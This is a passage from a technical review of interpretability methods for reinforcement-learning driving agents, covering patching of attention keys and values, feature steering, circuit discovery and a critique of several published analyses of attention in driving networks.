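Patching can separate the two routes by which A's closing speed reaches the action. A researcher can copy in the key that A would have with a closing speed of 0 and leave A's value alone, or do the reverse. In the three-vehicle example, this gives:

| Closing speed set to 0 in | Attention on A | SLOWER | NO-OP | FASTER | SLOWER minus FASTER |
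|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.943 | 2.35 | 0.50 | −1.10 | 3.45 |
| the key only | 0.598 | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 1.37 |
| the value only | 0.943 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.16 | −0.32 |
| both | 0.598 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.54 | −1.02 |

Changing the key takes more than a third of the attention away from A, but the agent still brakes. It accelerates only when the value changes, so the value route determines the action in this example.

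That conclusion depends on how close the decision was. If the direct path favoured FASTER by 4 instead of 2, the agent would still brake, with a gap of 1.45, but changing either the key or the value would make it accelerate. It's better to report the gaps than only whether the action flipped.

The size of each route's effect also depends on the starting scene. When closing speed is removed from the scene where A approaches, the key accounts for 46% of the total change and the value for 84%. When it is inserted into the scene where A has stopped approaching, the key restores only 16% and the value 54%. The percentages don't add up to 100 in either direction because the attention weight multiplies the value, so each route's effect depends on the state of the other. Running the test in both directions gives a range for each route, which seems less misleading than a single percentage.

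This test works on each head of the trained network separately, with the network's thresholds and biases intact. It doesn't require linear encoders or a linear decoder. Only the mixture of key and value is artificial, since no real car has the key of an approaching vehicle and the value of one that has stopped approaching.

### Editing a feature direction

Some properties correspond to a direction in the embedding space rather than to a single input or component. The researcher can add a multiple of that direction to an embedding and measure whether the agent behaves as if the property had changed. The result can mislead if a large addition pushes the embedding outside the range that later layers received in training. It can also mislead if the direction represents more than its label suggests. For example, a direction labelled "closing speed" may also carry closeness if the two were correlated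 in the recorded traffic.

Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, studied a decision transformer that sees a key or a ball at the start of a gridworld episode and later has to turn towards the matching object. They found a direction in the model's embeddings that separates keys from balls and predicted that adding certain decoy objects would reverse this signal. The negative control was the unchanged first frame, and the positive control was a frame with the object swapped. Adding two decoys usually produced 80% to 90% of the swap's effect on the model's preference between left and right. The decoys moved the embedding less far along the direction than the swap did, which may explain the shortfall. Setting the embedding's value along the direction by hand produced a similar response.

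Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, changed the internal values of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent is a recurrent convolutional network with no attention layer. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from internal values, to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square and from which direction. A similar probe predicted where the agent would push boxes. They added vectors from the probes to the agent's memory to steer it onto a long route in levels where it normally took a short one.

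An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Steering the agent's own path succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and steering a box succeeded in 56% to 81%. Random directions of similar size succeeded in about 30% of the path levels, though the rate varied widely from one direction to another. For boxes, the 56% in the first layer is much weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions reached 32% there. The third-layer result is convincing, because steering a box succeeded in 81% of cases and random directions in 4%.

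### One decision or a whole episode

Most patching experiments end with a language model's answer to a prompt, but an agent's action changes what it observes next. An intervention on an agent can therefore be scored by its effect on the immediate action or on the rest of the episode, and the two scores can give different results.

If the researcher fixes the observation and looks at one decision, any change in the action values comes from the intervention. Over a whole episode, the change in return also depends on how the agent and the traffic respond afterward. Suppose a patch makes the agent's car accelerate once. At the next step the car ahead is closer, so the agent brakes harder, and the return hardly changes. The agent has compensated through the environment, even though its network has only one attention layer. In slightly denser traffic, the same patch might cause a crash and a much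 lower return.

A fall in return after an ablation doesn't locate a mechanism. If an agent crashes more often with a head ablated, the head may have carried information about approaching cars, or removing it may have put the agent's car in positions that were rare in training, where the rest of the network also performs badly. In highway-env, starting both runs with identical traffic keeps them comparable only briefly, because the other cars brake in response to the agent's car.

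One-step measurements can miss an influence that is small at each choice but adds up over a whole route, as Askari and colleagues' experiments show. Replacing the current city's embedding with an average greatly reduced the probability of LEHD's original next choice, while doing the same to the starting city had a much smaller effect. They then replaced the starting city's embedding with that of a city already visited and let LEHD finish the route. When the replacement lay in nearly the same direction from the current city, the new route scored 0.77 for similarity to the original visiting order, where 1 means identical. When it lay in nearly the opposite direction, the score fell to 0.39, and the new route was closer to the original in reverse (0.54).

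The effect did not extend to POMO, a solver trained by reinforcement learning, which kept a score of about 0.96 whatever the direction. The best evidence here for an effect that builds up over many steps therefore comes from LEHD, which was trained on supervised examples rather than reward.

For a driving agent, one could record ordinary episodes, apply the intervention to each recorded observation separately, and count how often the preferred action changes. This tests every component on the same states. Running whole episodes with the intervention active would then show whether those changes affect how well the agent drives.

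### The DreamerV3 circuit

Ablation tests whether the agent needs a component, while a sufficiency test checks whether a proposed circuit can do the task with everything else removed. Sobotka (2025) ran a sufficiency test in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*. DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment. It stores information from earlier steps in a recurrent memory and, unlike the driving agent, does not use attention over entities. The test used Switching Memory, a gridworld task that depends on this recurrent memory.

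The method learns which weights to keep while their values stay frozen. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, used a similar procedure on a Q-network and spelled out the steps. Each weight w_i gets a trainable number l_i. If the sigmoid σ(l_i) is above 0.5, the weight stays, and otherwise it becomes zero. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

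$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s,a) - Q_{\text{masked}}(s,a)\big)^2\right] + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(l_i)$$

The first term penalises changes in the action values, and the second penalises keeping weights. A decision to keep or drop a weight has no useful gradient, so the training step uses the gradient of the sigmoid instead.

In DreamerV3, Sobotka found subnetworks that kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. These circuits emerged early in training. Sobotka also used them to edit the agent's behaviour after training, with an average success rate of 90%, which suggests that the circuits affect behaviour in the complete network.

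Perhaps the most revealing result is that applying the circuits as masks improved undertrained versions of the agent. Learning a mask is a form of training, because choosing which weights to keep can add performance the network did not have. A small subnetwork that does the task therefore may not be the part that did it in the original agent.

The size of a circuit also depends on the agent and the procedure. Liu and colleagues removed only 13% of the weights in a gridworld agent and 33% in an agent controlling a simulated underwater vehicle, and most of the resulting subnetworks performed about as well as the full network. They may have kept so many weights partly because their loss requires the masked network to reproduce the action values themselves, including any amount common to all actions, which does not affect the choice. In the underwater task, the full network performed about equally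 on every target and had not learned a good policy, so matching its performance was not a demanding test.

Stricter tests exist for other kinds of network. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes a search method that also requires the rest of the network to perform badly without the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that each of 75 language-model circuits outperformed all 100 random subnetworks of the same size. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six. A circuit that passes such tests may still not be the only one, since *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found several sufficient circuits for the same task in one language model, each of which failed if any component was removed. It gave the components outside each circuit their values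 from another prompt instead of setting them to zero, which keeps the test closer to normal operation.

### A protocol for a driving agent

A sound test begins with matched scenes. To test closing speed, the researcher should change A's velocity and keep its position, the ego vehicle and the other traffic the same. Slowing A down is safer than reversing its velocity, because the features in highway-env constrain one another, and reversing velocity without heading creates a car that drives backwards. The researcher should also choose the output measure and record the expected direction of the effect before running the test, because patching results can vary considerably with the measure.

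*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls in a language model, and credits a circuit with an effect only if the intended patch outperforms both. One control patches the same heads with values from an example that follows the same rule but contains different words. The other patches an equal number of random heads outside the circuit. A driving agent with two heads has too few for the random-head control, but random directions of the same length would work, as they did in Sokoban. Patching the key or value of an irrelevant vehicle is another easy control.

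Researchers should then repeat the test on agents trained from different random seeds. Bush and colleagues trained their probes with five seeds, which shows that the steering result does not depend on one lucky probe, but not that another Sokoban agent would have the same circuit. Leurent and Mercat trained their driving network 120 times, and these networks are small enough that testing ten or twenty of them would take little compute.

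Finally, the circuit has to predict the effect of interventions in traffic that was not used to find it. The test should at least use new random starting positions. A harder test also changes how the other cars drive. In highway-env, cars in intersection-v2 detect neighbours that cars in intersection-v0 miss, and a circuit found in v0 should still predict the agent's response to an approaching car in v2.

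## The circuits reported for a trained intersection driver

The most direct application of these methods to a driving agent is an analysis that Dahra posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2025. Dahra did it as a project for a BlueDot Impact course on AI safety and spent at most four weeks on it. The analysis covers the QK and OV circuits of a retrained intersection agent but includes no interventions, so its account of how the agent decides is still a hypothesis.

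### The agent and its ten test drives

Dahra trained a deep Q-network with one attention layer, as Leurent and Mercat had, but with four heads instead of two. The network takes the usual seven features as input and has separate encoders for the ego vehicle and the other vehicles. Dahra compared the trained network with an untrained one. This is a useful control because a pattern that also appears in random weights can't be something the agent learned. However, some of the comparisons use the squared difference between the two networks' entries, which hides the direction of the change, so a drop from 0.5 to 0 looks the same as a rise from 0 to 0.5.

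In ten test episodes, the trained agent scored 8.6, 5.5, 3.0, 9.6, 8.5, −1.0, 9.0, −1.0, 6.5 and 7.6, an average of 5.63. Only a collision gives a negative reward in this task, so the agent must have crashed in both episodes that ended at −1.0. It may also have crashed in the episode that ended at 3.0, since eight points for speed followed by a crash would give that score.

Dahra concludes that the agent crosses the intersection with reasonable safety, which seems generous given two crashes in ten episodes. Ten episodes are also too few to measure the crash rate precisely, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

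The project's stated motivation was that crash statistics do not explain why an agent failed. But the frame Dahra examines in detail shows the agent successfully slowing down near the intersection, and explaining the two crashes would have been more useful.

### Features that stood out

Dahra looked for important features in four ways. The first row of the table below comes from multiplying the two layers of each encoder together, and the last comes from integrated gradients averaged over 30 episodes.

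| Analysis | Ego vehicle | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | y, cosine of heading | x, y, v_y, sine of heading |
| QK circuit | y (positive), v_y (negative) | x, y, v_y (positive), presence (negative) |
| OV circuit | v_x, v_y, cosine and sine of heading | presence, x, y |
| Integrated gradients | presence, x, y, sine of heading | not reported separately |

Position appears in every row, and Dahra treats the analyses as confirming one another. However, three of them are not independent, because the encoder weights, the QK circuit and the OV circuit all contain the same encoder matrices. A feature with large encoder weights will therefore tend to have large entries in both circuits. Integrated gradients is better evidence because it uses the complete network, including its thresholds and biases.

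The ego vehicle's velocity is among the strongest features in the OV circuit but is missing from the integrated gradients. This may be because the ego vehicle's features also reach the decoder by the direct path, which Dahra did not analyse. If the direct path lowers an action value by as much as the OV circuit raises it, the ego vehicle's velocity has no net effect on that value.

The integrated gradients were negligible for the untrained network. This is weak evidence about individual features, because the attributions must sum to the change in the output, and a randomly initialised network's outputs usually vary little from scene to scene.

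Dahra also recorded how much attention each head gave to each vehicle over one episode. All four heads attended to the same vehicles, though to different degrees, and to the ego vehicle at every step. Attention to other vehicles rose as they approached the intersection. Leurent and Mercat's two heads had divided the traffic by direction, but Dahra reports no such division. With only one agent examined, it's unclear whether this difference is due to the extra heads or to chance.

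### Which encoder produced the queries

Dahra's formula for the QK circuit has the same encoder matrix on both sides:

$$QK = W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_E, \qquad W_E \in \{\text{Ego}, \text{Others}\}$$

Using the ego encoder on both sides gives M_self, the matrix for the ego vehicle's own score. The matrix with the encoder for other vehicles on both sides would compare two other vehicles, which the network never does.

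In the notes on the second heatmap, however, Dahra describes entries that link the ego vehicle's y coordinate with the features of other vehicles. A heatmap with such entries would show the matrix M, which the network does use. Either the formula or the notes must be wrong.

The heatmap slightly supports the notes. According to its caption, the strong entries all lie in one row, which the notes identify as y. The encoder for other vehicles has large weights on four features, so using it for the queries might produce several strong rows. The ego encoder's weights changed most for y, which fits a single row better. This isn't conclusive, because the query and key weights could also suppress the other rows. Multiplying the trained weights again, with the ego encoder on the query side and the other encoder on the key side, would settle the question.

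### The importance of the ego vehicle's y coordinate

Dahra asks why the ego vehicle's x coordinate stands out so much less than y. The likely answer is in the simulator's source code, which the Farama Foundation maintains. Under the default settings, the ego vehicle always starts in the same lane, about 46 metres south of the centre, and its features change along the route as follows:

| Place | x | y | v_x | v_y | Cosine | Sine |
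|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, at 10 m/s | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| Entering the junction, at 9 m/s | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | −1 |
| Leaving it westward, at 9 m/s | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.45 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

On the approach, x never changes, so it gives the agent no information about the car's location. The y coordinate falls steadily until the car enters the junction, and the cosine of the heading changes from 0 to −1 during the turn. Together, y and the cosine describe how far the car has come, and they are the two ego features that Dahra found to have large encoder weights. This explanation assumes that Dahra kept the default lane and default absolute coordinates.

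If the notes on the QK circuit are right, the signs of its entries suggest a function for y that Dahra does not mention. The positive entry for y with itself adds an amount proportional to y² to the ego vehicle's score, and y² falls from 0.21 to 0.01 as the car approaches the intersection. The negative entry for y with v_y also raises that score while the car drives north, when v_y is negative, but adds nothing once the car has stopped. The negative entry for the presence of other vehicles lowers all their scores by an amount that shrinks as y does.

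As the car nears the junction, all of these changes would shift attention from the ego vehicle to the traffic. The agent would mostly ignore other vehicles while it is far from the junction and attend to them when it has to decide. One can check this by changing only y in recorded observations and summing each head's attention to the other vehicles.

The same row does not explain how the agent chooses between vehicles at the junction. Every entry is multiplied by the ego vehicle's y, so the differences the row creates between the scores of other vehicles are about four times smaller at the junction entrance than at the start. But the entrance is where the agent most needs to tell a dangerous vehicle from a harmless one. Other terms must account for the agent's choice there, perhaps including the product of the ego encoder's bias with the other vehicle's features, which is not in Dahra's matrix.

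### Claims about the actions

From the OV circuit, Dahra draws several conclusions about when the agent chooses each action:

- The presence of other vehicles raises the value of SLOWER.
- A high v_x of another car, which Dahra takes to mean that it is moving fast towards the intersection, lowers the value of FASTER.
- A high v_x of the ego vehicle lowers the value of NO-OP when a collision is possible.
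- The agent prefers FASTER when it is aligned with the road, because v_x and the sine of the heading have positive entries.

The statements about the ego vehicle do not fit its route. Its v_x is zero on the approach and negative after the left turn, so a high positive v_x never occurs. The sine of its heading is −1 on the approach, so a positive entry for FASTER in that column would lower the value of accelerating before the junction, and this effect would fade during the turn. If the entry belongs to the ego vehicle, as the phrase "aligned with the road" suggests, its effect on the approach is nearly the opposite of Dahra's reading.

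The claim about another car's v_x has a different problem. A positive v_x means that the car is driving east. It is approaching the intersection if it is still on the western side and moving away if it has reached the eastern side. Consider vehicle A, which is 30 metres west of the centre and drives east at 8 metres per second, and a mirror-image car that approaches from the east:

| Vehicle | Presence | x | y | v_x | v_y | Cosine | Sine |
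|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from the west | 1 | −0.30 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mirror image, from the east | 1 | 0.30 | −0.02 | −0.40 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If A and the mirror-image car both drive straight on, they are in the ego vehicle's way, because A crosses its path and the mirror-image car needs the same exit lane. Yet the two cars' features, except presence, are either zero or opposite in sign. In a linear OV circuit that gives both cars equal attention, if A's v_x lowers the value of FASTER, the mirror-image car's v_x raises it by the same amount. Dahra's rule can therefore hold only for traffic from the west, unless the thresholds in the encoders or the decoder correct it. The linear product of weights cannot show whether they do.

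Presence is the only feature that can push an action value in the same direction for both cars, which may be why it stands out in the OV circuit. Since even a vehicle driving away has a presence of 1, a large presence entry would make the agent more cautious in proportion to the total attention it gives to traffic. This would fit well with the possible role of the ego vehicle's y, and it is a simpler circuit than the one Dahra proposes. Confirming it would also require the presence entries for the other two actions.

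### Sensory, processing and motor layers

Dahra's broadest conclusion is that the network's three kinds of layer have different functions, similar to perception, thought and movement in an animal. The encoders have a sensory function, the attention layer processes what they detect, and the output layers have a motor function.

The architecture imposes most of this division before training starts. Even in an untrained network, the encoders receive the features, the attention layer combines information from the vehicles, and the output layers produce the action values. The labels would be evidence about learning only if the computation could have been divided differently among the layers, which is possible to some extent. For example, an encoder could compute how dangerous a vehicle is from its position and heading, or it could pass the features on almost unchanged for the decoder to compute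 the danger.

Training a second agent whose encoders keep their random initial weights could test whether the task requires learned sensory processing. If the second agent drove as well as the first, the task would not require it. Comparing several agents would also show whether they all divide the work in the same way.

Dahra calls the step-by-step interpretation speculative and marks two of its claims as unverified. One is that attention to presence and v_x increases when a vehicle approaches. The other is that the strong QK entries show the agent reacting to nearby vehicles. Both claims depend on whether the network computes a distance, which Dahra leaves open.

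### Conclusions that hold up

The positions of other vehicles probably do affect the trained agent's action values, because integrated gradients supports this finding without assuming a linear network. The observation that attention to a vehicle increases near the intersection requires no circuit analysis, but it comes from a single episode. The ego vehicle's y coordinate is plausibly important, since it stands out in the trained weights and its importance fits the route.

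The claims about specific features and actions are much weaker. Dahra combined the four heads and multiplied the encoder layers as if they were linear, so individual entries are unreliable. Dahra also doesn't report a second training run in the post, although the instructions on the *social attention* project page include repeating the training for several seeds. Another agent, trained separately, might divide its attention differently and drive equally well.

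Much of this is easy to fix. Splitting the weights into four heads gives each head 16 of the 64 dimensions. A full linear description would then consist of two QK matrices and two OV matrices per head plus the direct path, or 581 numbers, not counting biases. That is a lot to inspect by eye but very little to compute, and one could compare the numbers across ten agents.

### Testing for distance

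Only one of the strong entries that led Dahra to suspect a distance computation fits that explanation, the one between the ego vehicle's y and the other vehicles' y. The others pair y with x or v_y, and a squared distance contains no such products.

A better test would separate a vehicle's distance from its position on the road. Suppose vehicle A is again 30 metres west of the centre and an oncoming car is 15 metres north of it. The researcher keeps every feature of both cars fixed and changes only the ego vehicle's y. This changes which of the two cars is nearer:

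| Ego vehicle's distance south of the centre | Distance to A | Distance to the oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 54 m | 61 m |
| 23 m | 38 m | 38 m |
| 11 m | 33 m | 26 m |

If a head scores vehicles only by distance, giving nearer ones higher scores, A scores higher at first, and the oncoming car scores higher once the ego vehicle is 23 metres from the centre. If the head scores places on the road instead, the difference between the two scores stays the same wherever the ego vehicle is.

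The head may also respond to the cars' headings and velocities, which would add a constant to the difference between their scores and move the point where the order changes. Repeating the test with the oncoming car 20 metres north of the centre would help check for this. The ego vehicle would then be equally far from both cars when it is 14 metres from the centre. If the head adds a distance term to a fixed preference for certain headings, the score difference at this point should be the same as it was at 23 metres in the first arrangement. Testing more positions would make a coincidence less likely.

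Even if the result were negative for all four heads, the agent could still be using distance. The value vectors carry information about the other vehicles' positions, and the direct path carries the ego vehicle's, so the decoder could combine them. To find the route, the researcher could change the ego vehicle's y in the query alone, then in the direct path alone, and measure the gap between SLOWER and FASTER each time.

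### Testing whether the agent memorised the junction

Dahra also asks whether moving the intersection along the y axis would break the agent's decisions, to find out whether the agent has generalised or memorised. In the default environment, the intersection is always centred at the origin, and none of the inputs gives its location. The agent could therefore learn that y = 0.11 marks the entrance to the intersection and never be wrong in training.

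Shifting the vehicles' coordinates can test whether the agent relies on absolute positions, without building a new road. Adding 0.1 to the y coordinate of every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, describes the same traffic at a junction 10 metres farther south and leaves all distances between vehicles unchanged. An agent that uses only relative positions should assign the same action values as before, whereas one that relies on absolute coordinates should act as if it were 10 metres farther from the junction.

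These hypotheses also predict different driving errors. An agent that has memorised the junction's position should brake too late and enter it in front of other cars if the real junction moves 10 metres south, and should stop too early and wait on an empty stretch of road if it moves 10 metres north. Running complete episodes on the altered roads, with the original junction as a control, would show whether this happens. Testing shifts of 2, 5 and 10 metres would show how much error the agent tolerates.

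The agent could fail this test and still have learned its task well, because relying on absolute coordinates never reduced its reward. Testing whether this kind of network can generalise would require moving the junction at random during training, giving the agent the junction's location as an input, and then testing the agent with the junction at positions left out of training.

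## What attention weights alone show about driving agents

Dahra worked from the weights of a small network. Most researchers who study attention in driving agents use a simpler method, recording the attention weights while the agent drives and comparing them with events on the road. Attention weights are the output of the QK circuit, so this method leaves out everything the OV circuit does, but it also works on much larger networks, in traffic recorded on real roads.

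### Three agents with different rewards

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compares three agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. The agents drive in the simulation framework from *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025), which replays nine-second scenes of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The agent sets its car's acceleration and steering ten times a second, though the car usually follows the recording for the first second. A scene ends early if the car collides, leaves the road or runs a red light.

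At every step, the agent receives 280 tokens: 5 for the ego vehicle at successive moments, 40 for the eight nearest road users at five moments each, 200 for the road geometry, 25 for the traffic lights and 10 for the planned route.

The encoder is a Perceiver, in which 16 learned vectors supply the queries instead of the ego vehicle. These vectors are the same in every scene, so in the first attention layer, where Benabdelouahad and colleagues took their measurements, a token's score depends only on its own features. The counterpart of M has a single row for each query. The ego vehicle's position still affects the scores, because V-Max measures the scene relative to it.

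The researchers averaged the weights over all heads and queries, then summed them by token type. Such an average can hide a specialised query. If one query gave 30% of its attention to other road users and the remaining 15 gave them none, the average would be under 2%.

| Reward | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic | −1 each for a collision, leaving the road and running a red light |
| Minimal | basic terms, −0.2 for leaving the planned route, +0.2 for progress |
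| Complete | minimal terms, +0.2 for comfort, −0.1 for speeding, and a proximity penalty of up to −0.2 |

The proximity penalty starts when the predicted time to a collision falls below 1.5 seconds and grows as that time shrinks. The complete reward adds three terms at once, so one cannot attribute a difference between the minimal and complete agents to the proximity penalty alone.

### Attention and collision risk

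To measure danger, the researchers estimate how long the ego vehicle would take to hit each road user if both kept their velocity. The shortest of these times, the time to collision (TTC), gives a risk score:

$$\mathcal{R} = \text{clip}\!\left(1 - \frac{\text{TTC}}{3\text{ s}},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

The score is 0 when a collision is at least three seconds away, 0.5 at 1.5 seconds and 1 at impact.

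The paper gives the closing speed as (v_ego − v_j) cos Δθ. If Δθ is the difference between the two headings, which is the natural reading, the closing speed is zero for any car that crosses at right angles. Vehicle A, approaching the intersection from the west while the ego vehicle drives north, would have a risk of 0 until impact, as would an oncoming car moving at the ego vehicle's speed. The score would then mostly reflect the danger of hitting a slower car ahead.

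For each scenario, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation ρ between risk and attention to other road users, which measures how consistently the two rise and fall together. They kept the scenarios in which the risk score had a standard deviation above 0.2 and averaged the correlations with Fisher's transformation:

$$\bar\rho = \tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{arctanh}\rho_i\right)$$

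The transformation stretches the scale near ±1, where correlations bunch together. For the complete-reward agent, the average correlation was 0.291, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.125 to 0.442. Pooling all 3,676 time steps from 50 scenarios gave a correlation of only 0.088.

Pooling drives can mislead because their usual levels of risk and attention differ. Suppose that in one drive, risk rises from 0 to 0.4 while attention to road users rises from 6% to 8%. In another, risk rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and attention from 3% to 5%. Attention rises with risk in both drives, but the correlation across all four points is about −0.38. Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap between 0.291 and 0.088 arises instead because the pooled figure includes 19 scenarios in which risk hardly varied.

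The paper is inconsistent about how many scenarios passed the filter for the complete-reward agent. It gives 31 in most places but uses 28, the count for the minimal-reward agent, in two calculations. The correct count is almost certainly 31, because the paper also reports that 80.6% of the individual correlations were significant, which matches 25 of 31 but no whole number out of 28. The share of scenarios with a correlation above 0.3 is therefore 16 of 31, or 52%, not the printed 57%.

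In those 16 scenarios, attention to other road users rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk. But the researchers had selected these scenarios for a strong correlation, so some rise was almost certain, and the reported p-value of about 10⁻²³ means little. The tests on single scenarios also overstate significance, because they treat up to 80 measurements taken a tenth of a second apart as independent.

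### Attention to the route and in calm traffic

The reward made a large difference to how much attention went to the planned route:

| Kind of token | Share of all tokens | Basic | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | 3.6% | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% |
| Road geometry | 71.4% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| Other road users | 14.3% | not reported | 4.2% | 5.6% |

The column for the basic reward is weak evidence. It covers only three scenarios, totaling 157 time steps, and the agent crashed in two of the three, although it usually completes about 97% of scenarios. In the one scenario for which the paper reports all three agents, the road's share of attention is 47.6% for basic, 40.2% for minimal and 41.9% for complete. The gap between basic and minimal is about 7 percentage points in that scenario but 20 in the table, so much of the gap in the table may come from the choice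 of scenarios.

The minimal and complete agents drove in the same 50 scenarios, which makes the fall from 33.5% to 16.4% more convincing. Both rewards contain the same terms for following the route, so the complete reward's extra terms may have drawn attention elsewhere. However, the comparison seems to rest on one trained network per reward. Benabdelouahad and colleagues argue that only the reward can explain the differences, since all three agents started from the same random seed. A shared seed gives the networks the same initial weights, but it does not show how much attention would vary between training runs with the same reward.

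They also compared attention to other road users in calm phases, when the risk score was below 0.2. The complete-reward agent gave them more attention than the minimal-reward agent in 16 of 26 scenarios, by an average of 151% across those 16. The researchers call this a vigilance prior, a tendency to attend to other road users even when there is no threat. In the other ten scenarios, the difference was absent or reversed. A fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 26 tosses about one time in six. The largest increase they list, 564%, is from 0.6% to 4.2% of attention.

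More attention to other road users did not coincide with safer driving here. The complete-reward agent ended eight of the 50 scenarios early, by colliding or leaving the road, and the minimal-reward agent ended none. The complete-reward agent finishes about 97% of scenarios in general, so one or two failures would be normal. Either the sample or the analysed network must be unusual, and the paper doesn't discuss this.

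In five scenarios, attention to road users rose with risk for the complete-reward agent and fell for the minimal-reward agent. The paper gives figures for three of them: 0.61 and −0.39, 0.30 and −0.46, and 0.62 and −0.08, though the last pair is hardly a reversal because −0.08 is close to zero. The researchers suggest that the minimal-reward agent studies the road to plan an escape, but they did not test this. The two agents also steer differently, so after the first moments they no longer face the same traffic.

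A cleaner comparison would give both encoders the same recorded observations, so that differences in attention came from the networks and not from where each agent had driven. Training five or ten agents per reward would show whether those differences exceed the variation among agents trained with the same reward.

### Lane changes on a simulated highway

In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, Wan, Li and Kusari (2024) used Leurent and Mercat's attention layer on a straight three-lane highway in highway-env. Their agent observes up to six neighbours, the nearest car ahead and behind in its own lane and each adjacent lane, and controls throttle and steering directly. They first trained it to imitate a fully connected network, then trained it with PPO. The two-head version earned more reward than the one-head and four-head versions. It also drove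 farther than the fully connected network in 100 test episodes, but the attention versions generally came closer to collisions.

For the ten seconds before each lane change, Wan and colleagues plotted the attention weight on the leading car in the target lane against its distance. The weight tended to be higher, and to vary more, when the car was close. They show this in histograms and give no correlation coefficient. In one illustrated change to the left, the weight on the leader in the left lane rose until the manoeuvre, while the weight on the car directly ahead fell. One head attended to all the neighbours and the other only to the leader, which differs from the specialisation in the 2019 intersection driver.

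These descriptions are reasonable, but the paper also claims that the agent's action depends causally on the vehicles in the target lane. To support this, the researchers ran Iterative Causal Discovery on the attention weights, without changing the network or the traffic. This algorithm infers possible causal links by checking which variables stay correlated after accounting for the others. The resulting graphs do not include throttle or steering, so they cannot show what causes the action.

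The weights are also poorly suited to such an algorithm. Because they sum to 1, they are correlated even when the vehicles have no influence on each other. The paper's correlation formula makes this worse because it doesn't subtract the averages first, and since attention weights are never negative, its result is never negative either. If one vehicle's weight goes from 0.9 to 0.1 while another's goes from 0.1 to 0.9, their correlation is −1, but the formula gives 0.22.

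Wan and colleagues concede that their first set of graphs contains spurious links. They then compare the moment of the lane change with the moments five seconds before and after it. The links they emphasise appear to run from the lane change to five seconds later, so they could not explain why the agent changed lanes.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing had argued about such readings of attention several years earlier. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed that to count as an explanation, attention should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to a different output. They tested both conditions mainly on recurrent networks that classify texts or answer questions.

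The first test compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On a set of newsgroup posts, it was close to 0.1.

In a second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the output. In one negative review, the network gave the word "waste" a large attention weight. Moving the attention to "was" left the prediction unchanged at 0.01, and shuffling the weights typically changed it by only 0.006. They conclude that a heatmap highlighting "waste" would be misleading.

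Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first result but object to the second test. A network computes its attention weights with parameters trained alongside everything else, so weights invented separately for each text may be ones that no trained network would produce. They also argue that one valid explanation does not exclude others.

They therefore trained complete networks to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the new weights usually could not differ from the original ones as much as the invented weights had without changing the predictions. They then gave each network's attention weights to a simpler model that processes every word separately. On film reviews, this model reached an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and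 0.700 with the new weights. The original weights had evidently captured something useful about the words, but on one of the four datasets the new weights worked just as well.

Two of their other tests are simple controls. In the first, they replaced attention with equal weights during training. This hardly reduced performance on three of six tasks, and they argue that reading the weights is pointless for those tasks. In the second, they trained eight networks from different seeds to measure how much attention varies by chance.

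The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that a network can reach the same prediction with different attention weights, so the weights are not the only possible explanation of a decision. They disagree on whether the weights can still be a useful partial explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter make a good case that they can.

The intersection agent should do better than the recurrent networks in these tests. A recurrent network mixes words before it attends to them, so the position labelled "waste" also holds information about its neighbours. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed much more closely with gradients when the network encoded each word separately, as the intersection agent does with vehicles. On film reviews, the correlation rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

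Some of that agreement is automatic, however. In the simplified driving network with fixed attention weights, the gradient of SLOWER's lead over FASTER with respect to each vehicle's features is α_i times (2, 5), so gradients would rank the vehicles exactly as attention does. Deleting a vehicle is a better test of its importance, because gradients would assign importance even to vehicle C from the earlier example, whose removal would leave SLOWER's lead unchanged.

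Attention clearly matters in the three-vehicle example, where swapping the weights of A and B changes SLOWER's lead from 3.45 to −2.55 and makes the agent accelerate. For trained driving agents, the closest comparison to the equal-weights test is by Contreras and colleagues, who found that the ego-attention network earned somewhat more reward than DeepSet, which has no attention. The weights are therefore worth studying, but most of the performance does not require attention.

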